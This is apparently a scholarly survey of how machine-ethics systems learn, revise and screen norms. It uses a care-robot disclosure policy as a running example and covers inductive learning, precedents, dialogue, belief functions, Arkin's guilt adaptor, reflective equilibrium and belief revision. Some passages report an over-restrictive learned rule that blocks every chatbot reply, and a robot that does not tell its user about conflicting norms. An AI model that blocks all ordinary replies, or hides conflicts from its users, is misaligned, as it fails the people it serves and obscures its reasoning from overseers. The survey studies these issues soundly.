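Other moral considerations come in degrees, unlike an objection, which is either on record or not. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built several early systems around the idea of degrees. As Dyoub and colleagues describe them, MedEthEx (2005) gives advice on medical dilemmas, and EthEl (2008) mainly reminds elderly patients to take their medication. GenEth (2014) derives principles for autonomous machines in several fields.

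The systems follow Ross in considering several duties. Each duty has a weight, and an action's score is the weighted sum of how well it satisfies the duties. The systems use inductive logic programming to learn a relation from cases, `supersedes(A1, A2)`, which means that action A1 is preferable to action A2.

Here is an example with invented scores and equal weights. Anna refuses a pill, and the robot can accept her refusal or call the doctor.

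| Pill and action | Respect for her choice | Preventing harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart medicine, accept | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Heart medicine, call the doctor | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Vitamins, accept | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Vitamins, call the doctor | −1 | 0 | −1 |

If the experts agree with these totals, a learner could conclude that calling the doctor supersedes accepting the refusal when it scores at least *n* points higher on preventing harm. The difference is four points for the heart medicine and zero for the vitamins, so any *n* from 1 to 4 fits. The experts would have to judge a case in between, such as a refused painkiller, to narrow the range.

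A principle learned in this way must fit the old cases as well as the new one. If two experts give opposite verdicts on cases with identical scores, no rule based on the scores alone can fit both. Either one of the experts is mistaken or the scores leave out something relevant, such as whether Anna understood what the pill was for.

### A chatbot that learns one case at a time

Dyoub and colleagues designed a customer service chatbot that learns new ethical rules. It starts with a few handwritten rules, for example that giving a customer incorrect information is unethical. A trainer then types in simulated conversations and marks each reply as ethical or unethical. The system translates the text into logical facts, and a learning program called ILED revises the rules whenever they don't fit a new case.

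Their worked example begins with four replies about products:

| The chatbot's reply | Trainer's label | Replies the learned rules count as unethical |
|---|---|---|
| claims a health benefit without evidence | unethical | all replies |
| makes a claim that evidence supports | not unethical | those without supporting evidence |
| exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | unethical | those without supporting evidence |
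| exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | not unethical | those without supporting evidence, and those that spread a false belief |

After the first case, the learned rule classifies every possible reply from the chatbot as unacceptable. This is the simplest rule that fits, because the learner has not yet had an example of an acceptable reply. A chatbot that followed this rule immediately could not reply at all, so it should not be deployed until it has learned from examples of both acceptable and unacceptable replies.

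The fourth label is also questionable. Dyoub and colleagues write that it is unethical to stir up fear or sadness to manipulate customers, yet the trainer accepts a reply that exploits emotions. Any rule that fits this case has to allow such replies as long as they spread no false belief. The learner cannot detect the discrepancy because the principle is in the researchers' description but not in the store.

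The learned rules can't directly contradict the handwritten one about incorrect information. Both have the head `unethical`, so a new rule can only add to the replies that the chatbot must avoid. This makes learning safer in one respect, but a revision can still narrow an earlier learned rule too much. Costantini warns more generally that some of an agent's properties may be difficult or impossible to recheck each time it learns.

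Dyoub and colleagues tried the method on a small set of examples. They call the experiment preliminary, report no accuracy figures and leave testing in real conversations to future work.

### Revising a set of norms to fit use cases

Corapi and colleagues start from a complete set of norms that contains mistakes. The designer describes use cases, each with a sequence of events and the outcome the norms should produce. If the norms give a different outcome, the system searches for the smallest revision that satisfies all the use cases.

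To search for revisions, the system rewrites each norm so that its conditions become optional and it can acquire exceptions. For the care robot's disclosure norm, the result would look roughly like this:

```
tell(V) ← try(1, 1, relative(V)), not exception(1, tell(V)).
try(1, 1, relative(V)) ← relative(V), not del(1, 1).
try(1, 1, relative(V)) ← del(1, 1).
```

If the learner adds the fact `del(1, 1)`, condition 1 of rule 1 always counts as met, which amounts to deleting it. If it adds `exception(1, tell(V)) ← objects(V)`, the norm no longer applies when the resident objects. An ordinary solver can search for the smallest set of such additions, and the system then translates these additions back into a readable norm.

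Corapi and colleagues demonstrate this on a file-sharing network in which agents exchange parts of a file. After each download, an agent must share something before it may download again, unless it has VIP status. The initial norms omit the exception for VIPs, and a mistyped variable in another rule stops the program from recognising downloads properly. The norms also do not define misuse, for which an agent should lose its ability to download. In the use case, only the last of six downloads, by an agent called Alice, should be a violation.

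The first revision adds the VIP exception correctly, but deletes the mistyped condition instead of correcting it. The revised norms match every outcome the designer had listed, but still produce unwanted violations at every step, because the use case had ruled out only particular violations. The designer therefore adds that there should be no violations except Alice's last download, and that this download should count as misuse. The next revision corrects the variable and adds a rule defining misuse. It took 23 seconds on a desktop computer of the time.

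This method checks a revision against earlier decisions, but only those the designer has recorded as use cases. Apart from this check, the old norms can change unless the designer puts them in the fixed part of the program. A care home could, for instance, fix the rule that an objection must be respected and let the system revise the rest. The designer also chooses among the proposed revisions, and all this happens before the system goes into operation.

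In theory, the revisions eventually reach the intended norms if the designer supplies a complete set of use cases and the language bias allows those norms, though Corapi and colleagues acknowledge that this is an ideal. The computation takes longer as the number of rules, time steps, errors and permitted conditions grows.

Later work has replaced handwritten use cases with records of what agents did. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) includes a summary by Mehdi Dastani of one such method, which revises norms to better separate behaviour that serves the system's objectives from behaviour that does not. According to Dastani, the revised norms are significantly more accurate at this than the originals. Whether they are also ethically better depends on the objectives.

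### Building norms from precedents

A home could also let its staff decide cases as they arise and treat each decision as a precedent. Ilaria Canavotto, John Horty and Eric Pacuit are exploring this approach, which is modelled on common law courts. Canavotto explains in Ciabattoni and colleagues' report that it lets a body of norms grow piecemeal from many people's decisions about particular circumstances. She discusses a robot childminder as a possible application.

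The approach uses what Horty and others call the reason model. A precedent records the considerations on each side, the decision, and the reason for it. The decision ranks that reason above all the opposing considerations in that case. A later decision is acceptable only if its ranking does not contradict the existing ones.

Take the night when Anna went to hospital. Her objection counted in favour of silence, while her hospital stay and her daughter's status as next of kin counted in favour of telling. Suppose the nurse chose silence because of the objection. The precedent then ranks the reasons as follows:

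```
{hospital, next_of_kin}  <  {objects}
{hospital}               <  {objects}
```

A month later, another resident who has objected goes to hospital. A different nurse wants the robot to tell the resident's son, and gives the hospital stay as the reason. The robot cannot accept this decision because it would rank `hospital` above `objects` and contradict the precedent.

Suppose the resident is also dying. No precedent has ranked an objection above `dying`, so the nurse may decide that the robot should tell the son because his mother is dying. But she cannot justify this decision by the hospital stay alone, since that would again contradict Anna's case. Her stated reason matters as much as the decision itself because it determines which later cases the decision affects.

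In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, Canavotto and Horty defend a richer version of this model, which includes intermediate factors between the basic facts of a case and the broad issues it raises. Trevor Bench-Capon had argued that such factors don't affect how precedents constrain later decisions. In the care home, visiting every day and handling a resident's money might both support the intermediate factor "close to the resident". A precedent that relied on closeness could then be relevant to a friend as well as a daughter.

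This method checks new decisions against earlier ones more explicitly than the other methods for learning from cases, since every new decision has to pass the check. But an early mistake constrains later decisions, so a care home would need a procedure for overruling earlier decisions, as courts have for precedents.

### Adding and removing norms in conversation

Sometimes the staff already know which rule they want and only need to tell the robot. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque et al., 2019) demonstrates an agent that accepts such instructions in English. In the paper's example, a robot goes shopping for a user who wants glasses and a watch but has given it enough money for only one. It has a rule to leave the shop with everything and a stronger rule against stealing, so it buys the glasses and leaves.

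The user can add a norm with "you must" or "you mustn't", and remove one with "you don't have to" or "you may". When the user says that the robot must not leave the store, the robot accepts the norm and keeps the old rule about leaving with everything. The two rules conflict, but the robot doesn't tell the user this. It gives the newest norm priority, and if the user asks which rules it has broken, its answer now includes leaving the store.

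The user can also check the consequences of a new norm before adopting it, but only if they think to ask. If the user asks the robot to suppose that it did not have to leave with everything, the robot works out that it would simply have left the store, breaking no rules. A user who still wants the glasses can then see that the old rule was the robot's only reason for buying anything. The command "make it so" turns the hypothetical change into a real one.

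To remove a norm, the user must identify the stored norm exactly. If a care robot of this kind had a ban on telling anyone about Anna's health, it would find no match for "you may tell the priest". Olson's system would treat the same sentence as an exception to the ban.

The two systems also interpret some phrases differently. In Kasenberg and colleagues' system, "you can not" removes a duty and "you can't" creates a ban. Olson's system treats "can not" as a ban as well. If a nurse tells the robot "you can not phone the daughter", the robot would be released from a duty to phone under Kasenberg and colleagues' system and forbidden to call under Olson's.

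### Turning sentences into norms

Olson's system uses a general parser and about fifty handwritten rules to turn an English sentence into a stored norm. Each norm has separate slots for the action, the context and the verdict. For example, the system reads "You should not eat in the library" and stores eating as the action, being in a library as the context, and "impermissible" as the verdict. Because the slots are separate, a speaker could in principle supply the context later, but the system currently looks for it only within one sentence.

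Olson ran the system on 105 sentences. Fifty of them stated norms and came from sources such as etiquette books and websites. He wrote the other 55 as distractors. For example, "Karli yelled in the library" mentions an action and a place but states no norm.

| | Classified as a norm | Classified as no norm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 sentences stating a norm | 48 | 2 |
| 55 distractors | 2 | 53 |

Precision and recall are therefore both 48/50, or 96%. Olson also judged the translations of all 48 correctly detected norms to be accurate. But he calls these sentences his training dataset, so the figures measure how well the rules handle familiar sentences, not new ones. The system also depends on preferences he set by hand, for instance that "eat" more likely means having a meal than eating in general. Without these preferences, it detected all 50 norms but translated them less accurately.

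Both of the norms that the system missed were permissions, such as "You can play songs at concerts". If a robot treats everything as forbidden unless someone permits it, missing a permission would only make it too cautious. The system also ignores who a norm is about, which could cause more trouble in a care home. It would interpret "Karli should not eat in the library" as a ban for everyone.

For a second experiment, Olson and Roberto Salas-Damian added 57 rules about privacy and connected the system to SocialBot, which shares university members' likes and dislikes with other users. SocialBot checks a person's norms each time it is about to share something about her. Olson describes how the same check would work for medical records:

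1. The robot is about to tell someone that Karli has dementia, and Karli has forbidden it to share her medical records.
2. It creates a temporary store and adds an imaginary event in which it shares the dementia diagnosis.
3. It asks whether this event is a case of sharing Karli's medical records. Its background knowledge classifies a dementia record as a medical record, so the answer is yes and the ban applies.
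4. It looks for a permission that covers the event and that the ban does not defeat. If it finds none, it refuses.

In 1,536 synthetic dialogues covering the different types of conflict between norms, SocialBot always gave the response the researchers had marked as correct. This is good evidence that the conflict rules work as intended on sentences the parser can handle. The dialogues do not test SocialBot on the ways people phrase such requests in practice.

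SocialBot compares norms only when it is about to act, so it may not discover a conflict until long after the person who gave the instruction has left. It also treats duties as permissions. If Karli says the robot must share her records with her children, it may share them when they ask, but it won't contact them on its own initiative.

### Translating whole rulebooks

Writing parsing rules by hand is too laborious for a long rulebook. The Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) describes a project, AXAIS, that aims to automatically translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain. The project, led by Agata Ciabattoni, John Horty and Cristinel Mateis, combines language processing with logic and legal reasoning.

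Traffic codes show why it is difficult to translate instructions into logic. In Ciabattoni and colleagues' report, Louise Dennis describes her group's formalisation of the UK Highway Code. The code distinguishes what drivers legally "must" do from what they "should" do, but Olson's parser translates both words as "obligatory". Some of the code's rules also rely on norms that it does not spell out, such as being considerate to other road users. A translator can turn this norm into an atom called `considerate`, but the robot would still be unable to determine when to apply it.

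Language models could do much of the parsing, and storing their output as explicit norms has an advantage over relying on the models directly. Jan Broersen argues in the same report that systems like ChatGPT can answer ethical questions but do not base their own behaviour on that knowledge. A logic-based agent would reason from the translated norms, and a person could read them first. However, the reader may not notice that a norm has lost an exception, because it still looks sensible without it. A home could catch some of these errors by testing the translation on use cases like those of Corapi and colleagues. If the robot tells a relative in a case where the resident objected, the translation has probably dropped the exception.

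### Combining several people's testimony

A robot that learns from conversation also has to deal with people who disagree. Olson's theory estimates what a group believes from what its members say and how reliable each statement is. It uses belief functions, which are similar to probabilities but can assign weight to a set of possible answers without dividing that weight among them.

Suppose the robot wants to know whether the staff think it should phone relatives about minor falls. The possible answers are that the call is obligatory, optional or forbidden. A nurse says in a relaxed conversation that the robot doesn't have to phone, and the robot gives her statement a reliability of 0.9. That 0.9 supports "optional or forbidden", and the remaining 0.1 supports no particular answer. The cook, whom the manager has just scolded, says that the robot must phone, and the robot gives this statement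 a reliability of only 0.3. The numbers come from Olson's example about wearing shoes in public.

To combine the two statements, the robot multiplies the weights and finds what each pair has in common:

| | Cook: obligatory (0.3) | Cook: no information (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse: optional or forbidden (0.9) | contradiction, 0.27 | optional or forbidden, 0.63 |
| Nurse: no information (0.1) | obligatory, 0.03 | no information, 0.07 |

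It discards the contradiction and divides the other values by 1 − 0.27 = 0.73, so that they add up to 1 again:

```
optional or forbidden:   0.63 / 0.73  ≈  0.863
obligatory:              0.03 / 0.73  ≈  0.041
no information:          0.07 / 0.73  ≈  0.096
```

The direct support for "optional or forbidden" is 0.863. If all the uncommitted weight also went to this answer, the support would be 0.959. Olson accepts a belief when the average of these two numbers is at least 0.9, a threshold he admits is arbitrary. The average is 0.911, so the robot concludes that the staff don't think it has to phone. If one more person said it must phone, again with a reliability of 0.3, the average would fall to about 0.86 and the robot would no longer conclude this.

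The result therefore depends heavily on the reliability estimates. Olson suggests that a listener should estimate a speaker's reliability by asking how often it would speak honestly in the speaker's position. A robot lacks the experience to do this, which he acknowledges is a serious problem for AI. One person could also sway the result by making many statements, so he suggests that it may be necessary to count only each speaker's most recent one.

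The method ensures that the robot never attributes to the staff two incompatible verdicts on the same action in the same situation. It does not compare verdicts on different actions, so the robot could conclude that the staff forbid sharing health news but allow telling a neighbour about a fall, without detecting any conflict. Olson's calculus for individual speakers would detect the conflict, but he leaves combining that calculus with this method to future work.

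## How can an agent revise its ethics from within?

In the methods for learning and adopting norms, a person prompts the agent to change its norms by labeling a case, deciding one or giving an instruction. An agent can also change what it may do without such a prompt. An EVOLP program can assert a new rule, and the robot in the princess story switches on its utilitarian rule by itself, but in both cases a programmer wrote the rule beforehand. Other researchers have looked for the prompt in the agent's record of its own conduct, in a number that stands for an emotion, and in reflection on how its judgments and principles fit together.

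The care home's disclosure policy is a useful test for all of these. The robot may tell relatives about a resident's health until she objects, so it treats her silence as agreement. If this is wrong and nobody has told the robot, could it find the mistake itself?

### Rules about rules

Costantini lets an agent check its actions with metarules, which are rules about the agent's other rules and actions. A metarule must mention an action without performing it. In ordinary first-order logic, a predicate such as `tell` cannot be an argument of another predicate, so the language uses a name for it, `tell'`, as the argument instead. The special predicate `solve` then specifies when the agent may perform a named action, and `solve_not` specifies when the agent must block it.

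Here is one of Costantini's metarules, followed by two facts from the care home:

```
solve_not(execute_action'(Act)) ← present_context(C), ethical_exception(C, Act).
ethical_exception(dining_room, tell'(Visitor)).
present_context(dining_room).
```

Suppose the stepson asks for news in the dining room:

1. The disclosure norm permits the robot to tell him, so the robot attempts `execute_action(tell(stepson))`.
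2. Before the robot says anything, the interpreter forms the name of this step, `execute_action'(tell'(stepson'))`, and looks for metarules that apply to it.
3. The metarule matches. The robot is in the dining room, and the store lists telling as an exception there, so `solve_not` succeeds.
4. The interpreter returns to the ordinary program and cancels the action.

If the two of them move to the resident's room, the context changes, `solve_not` fails and the same action goes ahead. The disclosure norm doesn't change. Because the metarule covers every action, the home can add an exception for another action or room by storing one fact.

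A `solve` rule is meant to work the other way round, so that the action goes ahead only if the rule succeeds. Costantini's formal definition doesn't quite capture this. It accepts only models that satisfy these two conditions, where ↑A is the name of A:

```
A   ←  solve(↑A)
¬A  ←  solve_not(↑A)
```

The second condition blocks forbidden actions as intended. But the first makes approval sufficient for an action, not necessary, so it also allows a model in which the robot acts without approval. A programmer who wants to require approval has to add a separate condition.

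Costantini uses run-time constraints for conduct that extends over time. Each constraint specifies a property, when it should hold, how often to check it and how to react if it fails. One example keeps an office between 19 and 21 degrees during working hours and checks the temperature every ten minutes. The reaction can also change the agent's plans. One constraint drops any goal that the designer has not specified or the user has not approved. Another blocks use of a resource, such as water, once the supply is too low, and a milder version still allows small amounts. When traffic holds up an ambulance, a constraint replaces it with a helicopter or a boat, whichever would arrive sooner.

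A periodic check can miss a violation that begins and ends between two checks. Costantini suggests checking more often or leaving a safety margin. Either is enough for a heating system, which can make up for a missed reading, but the care robot cannot take back what it has told someone. Metarules run before each action, so they are better suited to disclosures.

Costantini's experiments measure only speed. An agent had to keep duplicates out of a queue of up to 500 requests, and the version with built-in support for such checks became faster than plain Prolog as the queue grew. This suggests that agents can check themselves without becoming too slow, but the experiments don't test whether self-checking improves their behavior.

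These checks would not find the mistake in the disclosure policy either. Costantini describes the approach as "agnostic" about ethics, meaning that the designer or a learning program has to define what counts as ethical. If that definition treats silence as agreement, the metarules will approve every disclosure the policy allows. Costantini does envisage a robot that refuses to carry out a built-in behavior because it conflicts with a rule the robot learned later. In that case, though, the learned rule corrects the mistake, and the self-check only enforces that rule.

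### A number that stands for guilt

Costantini compares these checks to the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed for military robots. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes how the governor checks each proposed use of force against prohibitions from the laws of war. In one simulation, a drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the governor stops it from firing because the cemetery counts as a protected cultural site.

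The governor acts before the robot fires, and a second component, the ethical adaptor, acts afterwards. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) introduced this component, which changes the robot's behaviour through a variable that represents guilt. Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot does not feel anything. The variable is a number that rises when the robot causes more harm than it predicted or when people criticise what it did.

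After each attack, the robot estimates the damage and compares it with the estimate it made beforehand. If the actual damage exceeds the expected damage by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds

```
guilt  =  a × (β − θ),     where  β  =  σ1β1 + σ2β2 + σ3β3 + σ4β4 + τ
```

The values β1 to β4 measure different kinds of harm, and each has a weight σ. Operators can contribute through τ. The threshold θ is set for the robot at the start of the mission, and the factor a shrinks as the mission becomes more important.

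In the simulation, an unmanned helicopter patrols two combat zones with guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit in the first zone, expecting no harm to civilians. Two civilians die, and the blast badly damages a nearby building. The published calculation leaves out θ and τ:

| Kind of harm | Weight | Amount | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | infinite | 0 | 0 |
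| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The total is 77, and the factor for a mission of medium importance is 0.75, so the robot's guilt rises to 57.75. This exceeds the threshold for the most destructive weapons, so the adaptor switches off the bombs. In the second zone, the helicopter has to use its missiles. Civilian casualties again exceed the estimate, guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor switches off all the weapons. The helicopter can still carry out reconnaissance. Guilt can only rise during a mission, and the weapons stay off until an operator overrides the adaptor or people review the mission.

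Arkin and colleagues chose all these numbers arbitrarily to demonstrate the mechanism, but the structure of the formula has consequences that better numbers would not remove. The two deaths themselves contribute only 2 of the 77 points, and the other 75 are for harm beyond the permitted level. If the robot had predicted the harm correctly, its self-assessment would not have added any guilt. The same attack would also add 77 points on a mission of low importance but 38.5 on one of high importance.

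This kind of adaptor would therefore miss a wrong principle if the robot predicts its effects correctly. Suppose the care robot tells relatives news about residents who have not said whether they agree to this, and it correctly expects the news to stay in the family. Its guilt stays at zero, no matter how many of the residents would have minded. If a relative unexpectedly posts the news online, guilt rises, and the robot might lose its permission to share detailed reports and later its permission to share any news. But the adaptor only tightens permissions, so the norm that treats silence as agreement stays in the store, and the robot would follow it again once a review restored its permissions.

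The design also includes a step that comes closer to changing the robot's norms. After a mission, the system would analyze what had caused the guilt and could add prohibitions for future ones. Arkin and colleagues had not implemented this step.

In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to extend the approach to the care of elderly people and children, and to add emotions such as compassion and remorse. One difficulty is that the adaptor relies on a clear order from more to less destructive weapons, with holding fire as the safest option. A care robot has no such order. If guilt about one disclosure stopped the robot from sending any messages, it might fail to tell a daughter that her mother was in hospital. The care home would have to decide which permissions guilt may remove, and the right answer could vary between residents.

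### Fitting judgments and principles together

Reflective equilibrium is a method for revising both judgments and principles. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) credits Nelson Goodman with first proposing it, to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls with naming it and bringing it into ethics. A person starts with her judgments, looks for principles that account for them, and adjusts each to the other until they fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that the judgments can be about particular cases or quite general. They count as judgments because she actually holds them, whereas the principles are candidates for representing her outlook.

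Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this into a procedure that a computer can run. The agent has a set of commitments C and a theory T, which consists of one or more principles. Both come from a fixed pool of sentences and their negations, and the modeller specifies which sentences imply which. The agent tries to maximise this score, where C0 is the set of commitments it started with:

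```
Z(C, T | C0)  =  αA · A(C, T)  +  αS · S(T)  +  αF · F(C | C0)
```

The three weights α add up to 1. *Account* (A) measures how well the theory's consequences match the commitments, *systematicity* (S) rewards a theory that derives many consequences from few principles, and *faithfulness* (F) measures how much of C0 survives. With N for the number of sentences, not counting their negations, the definitions are

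```
A  =  1 − (DA / N)²
S  =  1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of consequences)²
F  =  1 − (DF / N)²
```

DA increases by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which the agent has no commitment. DF increases by 1 for each initial commitment that the agent has reversed or dropped.

The agent chooses the theory with the highest score for its current commitments, then the commitments with the highest score for that theory. It repeats these two steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. Since the score never falls and the pool is finite, the process always ends.

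Beisbart and colleagues test the model on seven abstract sentences. The care home could fill them in like this:

| | Sentence | Implies |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | Relatives may always hear about a resident's health. | s3, s4, s5, not s6 |
| s2 | People may hear about a living resident's health if, and only if, she has agreed. | s5, s6, s7, not s4 |
| s3 | Relatives may hear about it after her death. | |
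| s4 | Relatives may hear about it if she has said nothing. | |
| s5 | Relatives may hear about it if she has agreed. | |
| s6 | Relatives may not hear about it if she has objected. | |
| s7 | A friend may hear about it if she has agreed. | |

At the start, the agent accepts s3 to s7, which together describe the home's current policy, and has no view on the two general principles. These commitments are consistent. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, one possible run is as follows, with scores worked out from the formula:

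| Step | Theory | Commitments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a theory | s2, s3 | s3, s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.9705 |
| 2. Adjust the commitments | s2, s3 | not s1, s2, s3, not s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.9867 |
| 3. Choose a theory | s2 | not s1, s2, s3, not s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.9908 |
| 4. Adjust the commitments | s2 | not s1, s2, not s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.9918 |

Two more steps change nothing, so the process ends. The agent now rejects s4, the rule that silence is enough, and has adopted a principle that explains why. Neither metarules nor the ethical adaptor could have made this change.

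The agent has also lost s3, about what relatives may hear after a resident's death, although nothing contradicted it. At step 1, keeping s3 as an extra principle was worth making the theory less simple because the theory fitted the commitments badly. After step 2, the fit was much better. The formula squares the distance between theory and commitments, so one small mismatch now mattered less than having a single principle. At step 4, the agent removed that mismatch by dropping s3 from its commitments. A reasonable judgment can therefore disappear because it doesn't fit a simple theory.

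The choice of theory at step 1 was also a tie, because principles s1 and s7 score exactly as well as s2 and s3. The model picks between the two pairs at random. Choosing s1 and s7 leads to a theory with s1 as its only principle and the same final score of 0.9918. An agent with that theory would conclude that relatives may hear about a resident's health even after she has objected. Reflection can thus either correct the home's mistake or make it worse, even when it starts from the same policy and uses the same weights.

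### Does reflection only tidy up prejudice?

Critics of reflective equilibrium have long suspected that it mostly preserves what people already think. Beisbart and colleagues mention the philosopher Richard Brandt, who argued that the method is too conservative. According to this objection, if an agent starts with bad judgments and gets no new evidence, reflection will only make those judgments more coherent.

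Some of the test cases support this. Suppose the home starts with the same policy, except that it allows relatives to be told about a resident's health even if she has objected. Then there is no tie, and the process settles on s1, which turns the home's disregard for objections into a general principle that relatives may always be told. The agent drops its one commitment about friends because s1 doesn't account for it.

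Defenders of the method can reply that people rarely see everything their judgments imply, so tracing the consequences can show them something new. The model allows for this because an agent's commitments may contradict each other, as long as they never include both a sentence and its explicit negation. In another test case, the agent starts with s2, s3, s4 and s5. It believes both that a living resident must have agreed and that silence is enough. It finds the conflict by working out the implications, without any new observation.

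The agent then resolves the conflict by giving up s2, the requirement of agreement, because s1 accounts for its three other commitments. A person who noticed the same contradiction might instead give up the practice of telling relatives, because she was surer that residents should decide. The model cannot represent such differences in confidence, since it counts all commitments equally. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say weights for individual commitments would be easy to add. The weights would work much like entrenchment in belief revision, and someone would again have to supply them.

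The objection is therefore too strong if it means that reflection can never overturn a judgment. In the first run, the agent rejected a rule it had accepted, even though its starting commitments were consistent. But it did so because it preferred a simple theory. If account had all the weight, an agent with consistent commitments would keep them all and only add their consequences. Simplicity is a doubtful guide to morality here, because "relatives may always hear" is as simple a rule as "only if she has agreed".

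Beisbart and colleagues answer Brandt by pointing out that how conservative the method is depends on the weights. Later work makes this more exact for versions of the model that use plain distances instead of squared ones. *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants* identifies a line at which their behaviour changes drastically:

```
αA  =  (1 − αS) / 2
```

Because the three weights add up to 1, this is the line where account and faithfulness have equal weight. In these versions, bringing one initial commitment into line with the theory gains αA/N in account and loses αF/N in faithfulness. If faithfulness has more weight than account, the agent keeps its initial judgments, whatever the theory implies. So the designer who sets the weights also decides whether the agent can revise those judgments.

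The simulations measure how well the process raises the score, not whether it reaches better moral views. Beisbart and colleagues ran the seven-sentence example from 500 random sets of starting commitments. In 95% of the runs, the process ended with the highest possible score, and in 75% of those the theory matched the commitments completely. When they instead used their four test cases and varied the weights at random, the figures were 88% and 65%.

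These results do not carry over to the model in general. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) compares four versions of the model across a much wider range of settings. One test, which the report's chapter *Consistency* links to the worry about "garbage in" and "garbage out", was whether inconsistent starting commitments become consistent. The outcomes depended so heavily on the weights and the number of sentences that Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about how well the versions perform.

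Agents that reflect separately may also reach very different conclusions. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model in which every member of a community is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. They still found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria. Two care homes that gave their robots such a procedure could end up with different but internally coherent privacy rules.

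Beisbart and colleagues designed their model to study a philosophical method, and running it inside an agent would take a lot of computation. Each sentence can be accepted, rejected or left open, so seven sentences allow 2,187 sets of commitments, and 30 sentences allow about 206 trillion. The basic procedure considers all of them whenever it revises the commitments. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that an agent could change at most one commitment per step instead.

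The pool of sentences is a more serious limit because it stays fixed throughout the process. If nobody has included the principle that a resident must agree, the agent cannot arrive at it, just as an inductive learner cannot use a condition that its designer left out. The model also has no step for asking people questions, though an answer could break the tie between the two principles. If the home started out rejecting s4, the rule about silence, and kept its other judgments, the process would settle on s2, the requirement of agreement. The home could find out whether to reject s4 by asking the residents who have never said anything whether they mind.

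## Which changes should an agent refuse, and how can the rest be checked?

Suppose a stranger stops the care robot in the corridor and says, "You may tell everyone about the residents' health." Under AGM's success postulate, `p ∈ K*p`, the robot must believe this, no matter who says it. If the home has forbidden the robot to tell strangers anything, the robot must then give up that ban to satisfy the consistency postulate.

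AGM's defenders can reply that the theory only describes what happens after an agent has accepted something. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the postulates to groups and ask what every agent believes once one of them has gained a new belief. On this reading of AGM, the robot first decides whether to believe the stranger and revises its store only if it does. That makes the success postulate harmless, but AGM doesn't cover the first decision. Almeida and Casals describe research on non-prioritised revision, which includes this decision in the theory and lets the agent reject new information or accept only part of it.

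### Refusing all or part of an instruction

David Makinson's screened revision, from 1997, protects a core of beliefs. If A is the set of sentences the designer wants to protect, the agent accepts p only if p is consistent with the protected sentences it currently believes, and it keeps those sentences when it revises:

```
K#p  =  K revised by p, keeping A ∩ K     if p is consistent with A ∩ K
K#p  =  K                                 otherwise
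```

When the core includes the ban on telling strangers, the robot ignores the man in the corridor. But the core protects only what it contains or implies. If the man instead says that Anna has withdrawn her objection, he does not contradict any protected norm, so the robot believes him and may start talking to her relatives.

Selective revision, which Eduardo Fermé and Sven Ove Hansson introduced in 1999, allows partial acceptance. The agent first applies a function f that usually weakens the input, and then revises by the result:

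```
K∘p  =  K * f(p)
```

The function could limit each permission to what the speaker has the authority to grant. If the stranger said "You may tell everyone about everyone's health", the function would change it to "You may tell everyone about my health", which the stranger is entitled to grant.

In credibility-limited revision, the agent has a set C of credible sentences, which depends on its current beliefs. Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, give the general scheme, which Hansson and colleagues proposed in 2001:

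```
K∘p  =  K*p     if p is in C
K∘p  =  K       otherwise
```

Much of the theory concerns which sentences C should contain. Everything the agent already believes should be credible, and so should any sentence equivalent to a credible one. If "p or q" is credible, at least one of p and q should be. The disputed condition is single-sentence closure, which requires every consequence of a credible sentence to be credible too.

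Booth and Varzinczak reject single-sentence closure because an explanation can make an unbelievable claim believable. Their example is the claim that a five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles, which becomes credible when combined with the news that the King visited a local school that day. In the care home, the robot should refuse "you may tell everyone about Anna's health" on its own, but might accept "Anna has agreed to a newspaper article about her illness, and you may tell everyone about her health". The longer sentence implies the shorter one, so under single-sentence closure a robot that found the longer one credible would also have to find the shorter one credible.

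They replace this condition with a weaker one, that if p and q are both credible, so is "p or q". It follows that if a claim is not credible by itself but is credible with an explanation, it is also not credible when combined with the denial of that explanation. A robot that needs the newspaper article as a reason must therefore refuse the permission if it hears that there is no article.

The simplest of their constructions ranks possible worlds by plausibility and marks some ranks as impossible:

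| Rank | May the robot tell everyone? | Has Anna agreed to the article? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | what the robot believes now |
| 1 | yes | no | impossible |
| 2 | yes | yes | possible |
| 3 | no | yes | possible |

To process a sentence, the robot finds the lowest rank that contains a world where the sentence is true. The lowest rank for the bare permission is 1, which is impossible, so the robot refuses it. The lowest rank for the permission with its explanation is 2, so the robot accepts it. If the robot hears only that Anna has agreed to the article, the lowest rank is again 2, and the robot concludes by itself that it may tell everyone.

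Booth and Varzinczak prove that this construction yields exactly the credibility-limited operators that combine an ordinary AGM revision with a credible set meeting their conditions. They also study more general constructions in which each world has an upper and a lower rank. In the most general of these, an agent can lose beliefs just by hearing something it already believed.

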